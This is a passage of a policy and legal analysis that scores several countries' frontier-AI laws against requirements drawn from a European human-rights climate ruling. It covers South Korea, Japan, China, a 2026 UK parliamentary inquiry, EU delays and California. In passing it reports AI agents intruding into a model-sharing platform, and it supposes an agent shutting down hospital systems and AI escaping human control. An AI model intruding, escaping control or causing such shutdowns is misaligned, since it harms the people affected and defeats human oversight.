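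For now, even the small fines are mostly suspended. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that the ministry is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except for serious harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the grace period "multi-year" and quotes ministry documents describing its effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". A developer that skipped its risk assessment in 2026 without hurting anyone would therefore normally face no investigation, although assessments are meant to find dangers before they hurt people.

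The Act has separate rules for "high-impact" AI in fields such as hiring, lending, medical devices and drinking water. Park's main criticism is that these rules protect the companies that use AI rather than the people it affects. If a company uses a developer's recruitment software to reject a job applicant, the ministry counts the company as the "user" whom the Act protects. The only article that directly benefits the applicant is the one on impact assessments, which companies need only "endeavor" to carry out. Under the Convention, by contrast, states owe positive obligations to the people at risk. Article 32 largely avoids this problem, because the ministry's guideline on it is meant to protect the public.

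### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's law dates from 4 June 2025, and its main purpose is to promote AI. It requires little of developers (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate with government measures under Article 7, but the Act has no penalty for those that refuse.

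Article 18 requires Japan's government to adopt and publish a national AI plan. The first was the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025). Its only numerical commitment on safety is to double the staff of the national AI Safety Institute "immediately". The institute had about 30 people, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. The plan's benchmark was Britain's AI Security Institute, which had about 200 people.

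The Cabinet adopted a new plan on 14 July 2026. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, warns that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own, have made the risks considerably more serious. It promises to strengthen the institute further, evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, and pass the results to the ministries that write the rules. It also promises to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act, and that review could eventually lead to binding duties.

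The Japanese government calls its approach "responsible agile governance". Officials can rewrite a guideline far faster than a legislature can amend a statute, which matters when the technology changes within months. But a developer can ignore a guideline without legal penalty. The Strasbourg court was not satisfied even with a Swiss statute that set binding climate goals but left the concrete measures for later, and Japan has not yet set comparable goals for AI.

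### China's binding rules and its guidance

China has no general AI law. Scholars drafted one in 2024, but Park thinks China is unlikely to adopt it. Park lists four sets of binding rules, each for a particular use of AI: recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), deepfakes and other synthetic media (January 2023), generative AI services (August 2023) and the labelling of AI-generated content (September 2025).

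China's Interim Measures on generative AI come closest to regulating frontier models. Article 4 bans content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, among many other things. Under Article 17, providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Article 19 lets regulators inspect services and requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms.

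Regulators can use these powers against severe risks only where the danger is banned content. They could act against the provider of a chatbot that explained how to build a bomb, but would have a much weaker basis for acting against a model that could break into power grids and gave acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. Article 2 of the Interim Measures also exempts companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the Measures do not cover dangers that arise inside a laboratory.

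China addresses severe AI risks most directly in official guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, discusses loss of human control over AI and the help AI could give with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends safeguards, but companies have no legal duty to follow it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but does not specify what developers must do.

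### How the three countries score

All three countries are outside the Strasbourg court's jurisdiction, and on the strict reading they fail every requirement. None limits the total risk from frontier models, so all three fail (a) to (d). Japan and China also fail (e), because neither has enforceable rules aimed at severe risks from such models. South Korea fails (e) if Epoch AI's projections are right, because developers would then have released models above the compute threshold before the Act applied. The government could reply that those models did not meet the Act's other criteria, but it would still have suspended most enforcement during the Act's first year.

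The three countries score differently under the loose reading. China's scores are based on the four sets of rules in Park's list and the amended Cybersecurity Law.

| Requirement | South Korea | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) overall target | Met: Article 32 requires companies to mitigate severe risks | Not met: Article 13 provides only for guidelines | Not met: the Interim Measures restrict content and define no severe risk |
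| (b) intermediate targets | Partly met: duties increase once, at the decree's threshold | Not met: Article 18 requires a plan but no dated duties | Partly met: Article 17 adds duties for services that can sway the public |
| (c) evidence of compliance | Partly met: Article 32 sends results to the ministry but does not require it to publish them | Partly met: Article 16 makes the state study cases of harm | Partly met: Article 19 allows inspections, mainly about content |
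| (d) updating | Partly met: a decree can change the threshold, but Article 32 requires no regular review | Partly met: the Cabinet revises its plan often, but the plan contains no duties | Partly met: regulators can amend the rules but have no fixed date for reviewing them |
| (e) timely action | Partly met: the Act began on time, with fines deferred | Partly met: the government kept a deadline that concerned only planning | Partly met: regulators acted quickly on content but not on severe risks |

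South Korea is rated "met" on (a) for consistency with the EU, because Article 32 imposes a similar duty to mitigate risk and also does not specify how much risk may remain. The rating is weaker than the EU's because the duty may have applied to nobody when it took effect. On (b), the EU phased in its duties over several years, whereas South Korea's all took effect on the same day and increase at a single point, which two vague tests help to define.

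Japan's score on (c) is generous, because developers have no safety duties for the state to check. But it is consistent with California's score of "partly met" for reviewing incidents without checking safety frameworks, since Article 16 of Japan's Act requires a comparable study of harm. On (e), Japan brought the planning chapters of its Act into force within the three months the Act allowed. Those chapters set up a headquarters and a procedure but did not directly protect anyone.

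China's regulators acted faster than the others on the risks they chose to regulate. They issued the Interim Measures in July 2023, just over seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and put them into force five weeks later. A government that can regulate political content so quickly could presumably regulate dangerous capabilities too, so the gap in its rules seems to reflect its priorities more than its legal capacity.

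### National plans as a vehicle for safety targets

A plan that a government must renew regularly is well suited to setting intermediate targets and updating them. South Korea's Act requires a national plan every three years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Not the End but the Beginning*. Japan's Cabinet says it will revise its plan every year "in principle". But Article 18 of the Japanese Act sets no interval, so a later Cabinet could leave the plan unchanged for a decade without breaking the law.

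Requirement (d) is about keeping targets current, and Japan has so far updated only its policies. However, its plan can be updated faster than a statute. The Cabinet replaced the first plan after less than seven months because AI agents had changed the situation, whereas the first general review of the EU AI Act is due five years after the Act entered into force.

The plan would need larger changes to satisfy (b). Article 18 requires it to contain basic policy, government measures and other necessary matters. Parliament could add dated safety targets to that list and oblige developers to meet them. For example, the plan might require the AI Safety Institute to test 40 per cent of new frontier models before their release in Japan in 2027, 70 per cent in 2028 and all of them from 2029, when a ban on releasing untested models would begin. This would meet (b) on the loose reading but not on the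 strict one, because a country can test every model and still allow the total risk to grow.

Neither of Japan's plans contains anything like this. Both promise "appropriate benchmarks" for monitoring progress but do not specify them. Item 34 of South Korea's National AI Action Plan, which Park helped to shape, criticises the AI Basic Act's regulatory provisions as unclear and hard to enforce. It sets tasks for amending them but does not set a limit on risk.

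### Dated targets for using AI

Governments have been more willing to set numerical targets for the use of AI. In August 2025, China's State Council launched its "AI Plus" policy, which calls for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. These targets have the form that paragraph 550 requires for emissions, with a final figure, an interim figure and a date for each. The policy also calls for better risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but gives no figure or date for any of them.

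Japan drafted numerical targets for public AI use but did not adopt them. A draft of its first plan aimed to raise the share of the public using AI to 50 per cent and eventually 80 per cent, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* (2025). The share at the time was 26.7 per cent, as Azernews' *Tokyo targets major leap in AI use* (2025) reported. The draft also sought about 1 trillion yen, or $6.4 billion, in private investment. The plan that the Cabinet adopted later that month contained neither percentage, and the second plan refers only to a society in which "almost all citizens" routinely use AI.

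China's figures show that a government can set dated targets for AI where it has something to count, but not that it could do the same for catastrophic risk. Statisticians can estimate AI use by surveying people. If 26.7 per cent of the population uses AI, a random survey of 1,000 people will usually come within three percentage points of the true share, and another survey a year later will show whether the country is on course to meet its target.

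If a country went five years without an AI catastrophe and the yearly risk stayed constant, a statistician could use that record alone to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly risk above about 45 per cent. A government that wanted to show it had reduced the risk from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent would need other evidence, such as capability tests, near misses and attempts to defeat safeguards, and a defensible way of turning that evidence into a probability.

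Governments can set numerical targets for safety work, as Japan did when it promised to double the institute's staff. They could also set dates by which a given share of models must be tested before release, or a given share of serious incidents investigated within a month. Such targets would be as easy to check as a target for AI use. But they would measure effort, and a government could meet all of them while the dangers of the models grew faster than its inspectors' ability to test for them.

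## The UK's policies and the parliamentary inquiry of 2026

The United Kingdom is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights but has no statute on frontier models. It relies on policy papers, ministers' undertakings and a government institute that tests models with the developers' consent. In November 2026 a committee of MPs listed ten gaps in this approach, most of which correspond to one or another of the five requirements.

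British courts would offer little help to anyone challenging the lack of an AI law. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people enforce Convention rights against public authorities in those courts, but under section 6(6) a minister's failure to propose legislation to Parliament does not count as an unlawful act, so the complaint would probably have to go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

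### Existing regulators and a testing institute

In a March 2023 white paper, the government decided to leave AI to existing regulators, such as those for data protection and medicines. *Governance of AI*, a 2024 report by the Commons science committee, lists the five principles these regulators were to apply: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress.

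The approach outlasted the Conservative government that introduced it. In a written answer of April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that, for the great majority of AI systems, regulation should apply where people put them to use. This suits products with a known purpose. If an employer's recruitment software unfairly rejects women, for example, equality law already applies and the employer is responsible. It suits frontier models less well, because some of their dangers arise inside the developer's company before anyone uses the models, and others fall outside any single regulator's remit.

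The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to address those dangers, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to it for testing, according to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Narayan counted more than a hundred technical experts at the institute in October 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and notes that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness told an inquiry that AISI also shares what it learns with regulators such as Ofcom, which enforces online safety law.

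AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Within months of the Bletchley agreement, it had failed to get early access to some developers' models, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*, and the science committee wanted the government to name the companies responsible. AISI also has no power to act on what it finds. If its testers found that a new model could help a novice make a nerve agent, they could warn the developer and ministers, but the developer could still release the model. In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, proposed a dedicated regulator with powers to obtain models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identifies harm, as summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

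### The bill that lapsed

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the promise that July in the King's Speech, which set out its planned laws. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the planned bill would turn the developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties.

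The bill never appeared. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, was still making recommendations for it. Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI emergencies*, quotes the centre's finding that the government lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". In December an MP complained in the Commons that no AI bill would come in that session of Parliament. As an example of the harm caused by delay, the MP cited deepfake pornography, which the Online Safety Act of 2023 had left out and Parliament was only then addressing (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). The session ended in 2026, and the plan for compulsory testing lapsed with it. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer said that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" to do the same for AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

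Pressure grew after OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ministers rejected two of the more drastic proposals that month. One was a legal "kill switch" for dangerous models, which they thought would achieve little while the same systems remained available abroad, according to the BBC's account in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The other was a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. More than 70 MPs and peers supported the ban, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

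### The measures of 12 October 2026

The government's own programme, only some of which consisted of decisions, followed in October. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that ministers extended the use of frontier AI in government cyber defence after two pilots helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. Ministers also confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models.

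The parts that might have created duties were tentative. The government would "explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services against AI that escapes human control. It would also "look at" how organisations could identify and report near misses. In the coming months, it would give details of its support for AI verification, the checking of developers' safety claims. None of these commitments had a deadline. Narayan's message to developers was a request: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

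In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared AISI with the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said that earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that four inspectors made a modest start on enforcement. The comparison is less favourable to the government than he intended, because the inspectors were enforcing an Act of Parliament that allowed them to enter mills and prosecute the owners. AISI has no such Act to enforce, although it has far more expertise than the inspectors had.

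### The committee's inquiry

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began taking evidence the day after the speech. Its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), describes three panels. First, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why safety concerns had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond to that evidence, and AISI and senior officials appeared last.

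MPs had struggled to meet AISI before then. In a letter to its director dated 7 September, they complained that AISI had not confirmed a July request for almost two months and had then offered a date during the recess (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The delay matters for requirement (c) because Parliament depends on AISI for most of what it can learn about the models independently of their developers.

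The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party. The report begins with the economic case for AI, citing estimates that it could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. The committee argues that the country will get these benefits only if people trust the technology. It therefore considers regulation necessary for growth, though ministers often treat it as a hindrance.

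The committee cites the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. It also worries about open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which are cheap to adopt and hard to control after release. It praises AISI but finds that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

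The committee concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". This conclusion directly addresses the main weakness of the EU's Code of Practice, which lets each developer initially choose its own level of acceptable risk.

It recommends filling the ten gaps by combining five approaches: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights and remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention. It also recommends that the government publish a strategy explaining how old and new laws would fit together.

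Of the five approaches, the duty to prevent harm would change the UK's position most, and British law has a precedent for it. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public from risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The Act covers dangerous machines that Parliament did not foresee, and a similar duty on AI developers would cover dangers that nobody had listed in advance.

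### The ten gaps and the five requirements

The committee did not write its list with KlimaSeniorinnen in mind, so the matching below is approximate.

| Gap | Closest requirement |
|---|---|
| I. No definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | (a): the law sets no limit of any kind |
| II. No statutory power to obtain models | (c): the state needs the developer's consent to gather evidence |
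| III. No independent verification of safety claims | (c): nobody has to check what companies report |
| IV. Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | (a): developers have no duty to reduce risks before release |
| V. No evidence of safety required before release | (c), and also (a) if a model that fails may not go on sale |
| VI. No mandatory incident reporting | (c): the state may never hear of a failure |
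| VII. No power to restrict or halt deployment | None directly, but paragraph 538 expects supervision |
| VIII. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | (a): publishing a model's weights triggers no extra duty |
| IX. Weak liability and redress | None; closer to the Convention's right to an effective remedy |
| X. Weak protection for whistleblowers | (c): staff may know what inspectors don't |

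Half the gaps concern evidence, as one would expect when the state's knowledge depends on the goodwill of the companies it is studying. No gap corresponds to (b) or (d). The committee says regulation must become more flexible to keep pace with the technology, but this general wish falls far short of a timetable or a duty to review.

A second parliamentary report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), had already reached a similar conclusion in September. It examined discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, which are more familiar subjects for human rights lawyers than catastrophic risk. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the report called for an oversight body with real powers and a new law covering the whole AI supply chain.

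### The government's first answers

Governments normally reply to select committees within two months, so the formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* would be due in mid-January 2027. Ministers missed the 14 November 2026 deadline for replying to the human rights committee.

The government has responded informally. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and had AISI publish its letter briefing him on the danger. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should be a force for good. Burnham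 hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

The second and third guardrails overlap with gaps III and VI, so the government accepts much of the committee's diagnosis but not the remedy. On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Developers in the United States and China might respond to such a law by withholding their models from Britain, which Reynolds said would be "counterproductive". *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the statement that this was "not something any one country could pass a law for".

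Burnham promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would require the organisations it covers, mainly essential services, data centres and IT suppliers, to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. A hospital would have to report that an AI agent had shut down its systems, but the agent's overseas developer would not have to report that it had lost control of the agent the week before.

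### The UK's scores

| Requirement | Strict reading | Loose reading | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) overall target | Not met | Not met | No law obliges developers to reduce severe risks |
| (b) intermediate targets | Not met | Not met | No duties exist to begin in stages or tighten |
| (c) evidence of compliance | Not met | Partly met | AISI tests models and publishes some findings, but only by consent |
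| (d) updating | Not met | Partly met | Ministers and AISI respond to new evidence but have no duty to review anything |
| (e) timely action | Not met | Not met | The binding rules promised in 2024 have not arrived |

The scores on (a) and (b) follow from the lack of a statute. On (c), AISI probably knows more about frontier models than some authorities with stronger legal powers, but no statute sets duties that it could check developers against, and practice without a statute can be scored "partly met" at most.

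"Partly met" on (d) is a generous rating. It gives the UK the same rating as Japan, whose Cabinet revises a plan that contains no duties for developers. British officials follow the evidence closely, and policy moved noticeably between April and November 2026, but nobody has to act on that evidence. Even the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as drafted, allows up to five years between official reports on how its regime is working. AISI has found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete unaided doubles roughly every eight months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 180 times as long over a five-year gap between reports.

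The UK falls short of "partly met" on (e) because the Court requires action that is consistent as well as timely. The UK identified the severe risks early and promised to legislate against them, but then let the promise lapse. A more lenient assessor might still give it "partly met" here as well, because it opened a testing institute only a year after the release of ChatGPT. But Japan and China received that score for promptly putting legal measures into force, even though those measures did not address the severe risks.

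### Whether voluntary testing is a permitted choice of means

Ministers would argue before the Strasbourg court that they had chosen different means to the same end. Paragraph 543 gives states wide discretion over means, and paragraph 538 lets a state that neglects one measure fulfil its duty through another. AISI's work is also a good example of the advance studies that paragraph 539 requires. If a testing law drove developers away, the UK might have strong legal powers but fewer models to apply them to.

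The UK's voluntary testing does not meet paragraph 549 of KlimaSeniorinnen, which requires a binding national framework. A developer can withhold a model, and a later government can close the AI Security Institute. The Court's older cases on dangerous activities, which paragraph 538 summarises, also require laws. If frontier AI is a dangerous activity, the UK therefore lacks the required laws even if paragraph 549 applies only to climate change, as ministers might argue.

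Narayan has argued that existing law is sufficient. At Labour's 2026 conference, he said that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there, and he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought the minister was overstating the position. Copyright owners can bring a civil claim against a developer that trains on unlicensed material, but a developer may lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed. A company with enough money could therefore comply with copyright law and still build a model that nobody could control. Copyright law also doesn't affect models trained abroad and offered to British customers.

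The promise to "legislate wherever necessary" does not help the defence much either. The Court had difficulty accepting such a promise from Switzerland, which had at least put its climate targets into an Act and left the measures for later. Britain has enacted neither targets nor measures for frontier models. Burnham's public statement that the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point" further weakens the defence, because a government can defend inaction more easily if it doubts that a danger exists.

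Reynolds' concern about access deserves more weight, because the Court does not impose disproportionate burdens. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by leaving it. The size of the risk depends on what the law requires. If Parliament copied the duties in the EU AI Act, a company that already complied with them in the EU would have little extra work in Britain. A requirement to wait six months for British approval would be much more likely to keep models out.

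The claim that no country can act alone resembles Switzerland's argument about its tiny share of global emissions, which the Court rejected. The argument is stronger for AI. Switzerland could cut its own emissions, but Britain cannot supervise training in California, and blocking a model at home would not stop a foreign attacker from using it against British hospitals. Even so, a state only has to take reasonable measures with a real prospect of reducing the harm. Compulsory incident reports would probably meet that standard, since hospitals would learn of a dangerous agent wherever its developer was based.

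Britain's lack of a numerical limit would therefore count against it less than its decision to leave every precaution to the developers' consent.

### What the committee's proposals would change

On the loose reading, the UK's score on (a) would rise from "not met" to "met" if Parliament enacted the duty to prevent harm and defined the risks it covered. The UK would also go further than the EU if it filled gap I, because a public body would set the threshold. For example, the law might forbid the release of any model that more than doubled a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure. Such a threshold would only limit the danger of each model, so the score on the strict reading would stay at "not met" unless Parliament also set a date and a maximum for the total risk.

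The UK's rating on requirement (c) would probably improve to "met". A public authority with powers to obtain models, verify safety claims and demand incident reports could check developers without their permission. Parliament would have to add a duty to publish the results, since the EU was rated only "partly met" for lacking one.

Closing the ten gaps would not by itself satisfy (b). The UK could reach "partly met" or better with risk thresholds if a developer's duties grew as its models crossed them. Dated stages would also meet the requirement, but only if the Act itself set the dates. British statutes often let ministers decide when a provision takes effect, and sometimes ministers never act. The Easter Act 1928, which would fix the date of Easter, has still not been brought into force. On (d), the UK would remain at "partly met" unless the new law also required regular reviews of the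 thresholds and gave someone the power to change them.

Legislation could improve the UK's record least on requirement (e). A law passed in 2027 would come three years after the promise, and developers have released several generations of frontier models in the meantime, so the strict score could not change. The loose score could rise to "partly met" if ministers then kept to the law's deadlines.

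## Whether the EU and California acted in good time

The EU and California each passed a law on frontier models, while Britain promised one but let the promise lapse. Whether the EU and California meet requirement (e), timely action, depends on when their rules took effect and whether the authorities kept to their own schedules. California has done so thus far. The EU started its rules on systemic risk on time but postponed a larger set of duties, on uses such as hiring and credit, six days before they were due to begin.

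### The EU's schedule and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules took effect in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring began to apply in February 2025, the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025, and the power to fine their providers in August 2026. The Act also regulates "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan.

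The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The European Parliament voted for the law on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the new dates took effect on 27 July.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
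|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

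In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council give two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. Parliament and the Council argue that keeping the original date would have risked a significant increase in costs.

The member states' record supports the second reason. They had until 2 August 2025 to set up contact points for supervision. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that only eight of the 27 had told the Commission of one by March 2026. The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The guidelines were still a draft in July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. *The EU's Digital Omnibus* (CMS, 2026) reports that member states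 now have until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under supervision.

These reasons explain the delay but only weakly justify it, because the authorities' failure to meet one deadline is a poor ground for moving the next. The EU could also have taken the milder step of starting the duties on time and postponing the fines, as it had done for general-purpose models. This was possible because companies can comply without official standards, which only give them a presumption of conformity.

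Legislators rejected parts of the Commission's proposal. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of the standards, with final dates in case the standards were late. Paul, Weiss reports that the adopted law instead sets fixed dates, which apply whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission had also proposed to exempt providers from registering systems they judged not to be high-risk. The EU's data protection bodies objected, and legislators kept a simplified form of registration.

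The delay will have effects long after 2027. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A company that starts selling recruitment software to private employers in November 2027 may still be selling the same version in 2030 without having met the duties. Under the original schedule, it would have had to meet them from the first sale.

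### Whether the Swiss gap is a fair comparison

When the Strasbourg court ruled against Switzerland, Swiss law contained no targets or measures for 2025 to 2030. The EU's postponed high-risk duties leave a similar but narrower gap, because the EU has already written the duties into law and fixed their start dates. Other laws, such as equality law, apply in the meantime.

But the EU cannot rely heavily on those other laws, because the European Commission itself describes existing legislation as insufficient for the specific challenges of AI. The EU's position is also worse than Switzerland's in one respect. The Court criticised Switzerland for a gap that had not yet begun, and International IDEA notes that Switzerland had a revised CO₂ Act in force by 2025. The EU's gap began on 2 August 2026, and job applicants and borrowers must wait until December 2027 for the protection they were promised.

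The comparison is much weaker for systemic risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a general pause, because it did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models. The postponed rules cover systems such as hiring tools, which can ruin a person's prospects if they discriminate, but those rules were never the EU's main protection against a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

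The systemic-risk rules also had a planned gap, from August 2025 to August 2026, when providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. This gave companies time to adapt, but the Court has held that protective rules serve little purpose without enforcement. OpenAI's agents intruded into Hugging Face in the last month of this gap. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the intrusion from a company blog post.

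The Code of Practice was also late. The Act required it by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July. That left providers 23 days to study it before their duties began, still on schedule.

The AI Office used its new enforcement powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining those powers, and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

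The AI Office's capacity is less impressive. Its model evaluation unit has 36 staff, roughly a third of the number of technical experts at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In the Omnibus, legislators urged the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent specialists. In November, campaigners and researchers asked EU leaders for the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and test results, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

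### California's faster start

California moved quickly once it had settled on a narrower bill. AGORA dates the proposal of SB 53 to 7 January 2025. Newsom signed it less than nine months later, and its duties and penalties took effect 94 days after that, on 1 January 2026. European providers had a year between the Act's entry into force and their first duties, and two years before they could be fined. The European duties began five months before California's, but California could penalise a breach seven months before the Commission could.

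California's reports do not start until 2027 (CalMatters, 2025), so for the law's first year the public has the companies' publications but no official summary.

There is little public evidence of whether the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the Attorney General and the Department of Technology will be ready for their first deadline, 1 January 2027. Cal OES has at least begun to administer the law. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page sets out the duty to submit summaries of risks from internal use, and the office has recruited Michael Chen, who co-wrote a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53. A report on a proposed public computing cluster called CalCompute is also due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* entry in the state register showed no filing, but this did not indicate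 a delay because more than four months remained.

California has begun to reconsider how much its law should require. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before. The agencies had until 16 November to make recommendations, and the governor's office announced them two days after that deadline. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

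SB 1047, which could have taken effect in January 2025, would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. California had a reason to wait, because Newsom wanted evidence first, and the incidents of 2026 provided some. But if a state waits for evidence of harm before adopting a safeguard, that evidence may come from an accident.

### Legal dates and developers' dates

A state can meet all its own deadlines and still act too late if the danger grows faster than the state updates its laws. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, new capabilities may arrive faster than they do now. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

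| Date | Legal step | Distance from March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | First state reports under SB 53 | 14 months before |
| 1 May 2027 | California's criteria for independent verifiers of AI models | 10 months before |
| 2 August 2027 | EU duties reach models released before August 2025 | 7 months before |
| 1 January 2028 | Usual start date for a California law passed in 2027 | 2 months before |
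| 2 August 2028 | Commission's assessment of the AI Office's powers and resources | 5 months after |
| 2029 | California's register of AI auditors opens | At least 9 months after |
| 2 August 2029 | First general review of the EU AI Act | 17 months after |

California's two steps on verifiers and auditors come from recent laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. Making audits mandatory would take another law. Moses explains that Californian bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, and that an earlier start normally requires a two-thirds vote or another special route. Newsom also leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the Legislature will decide what to do with his recommendations.

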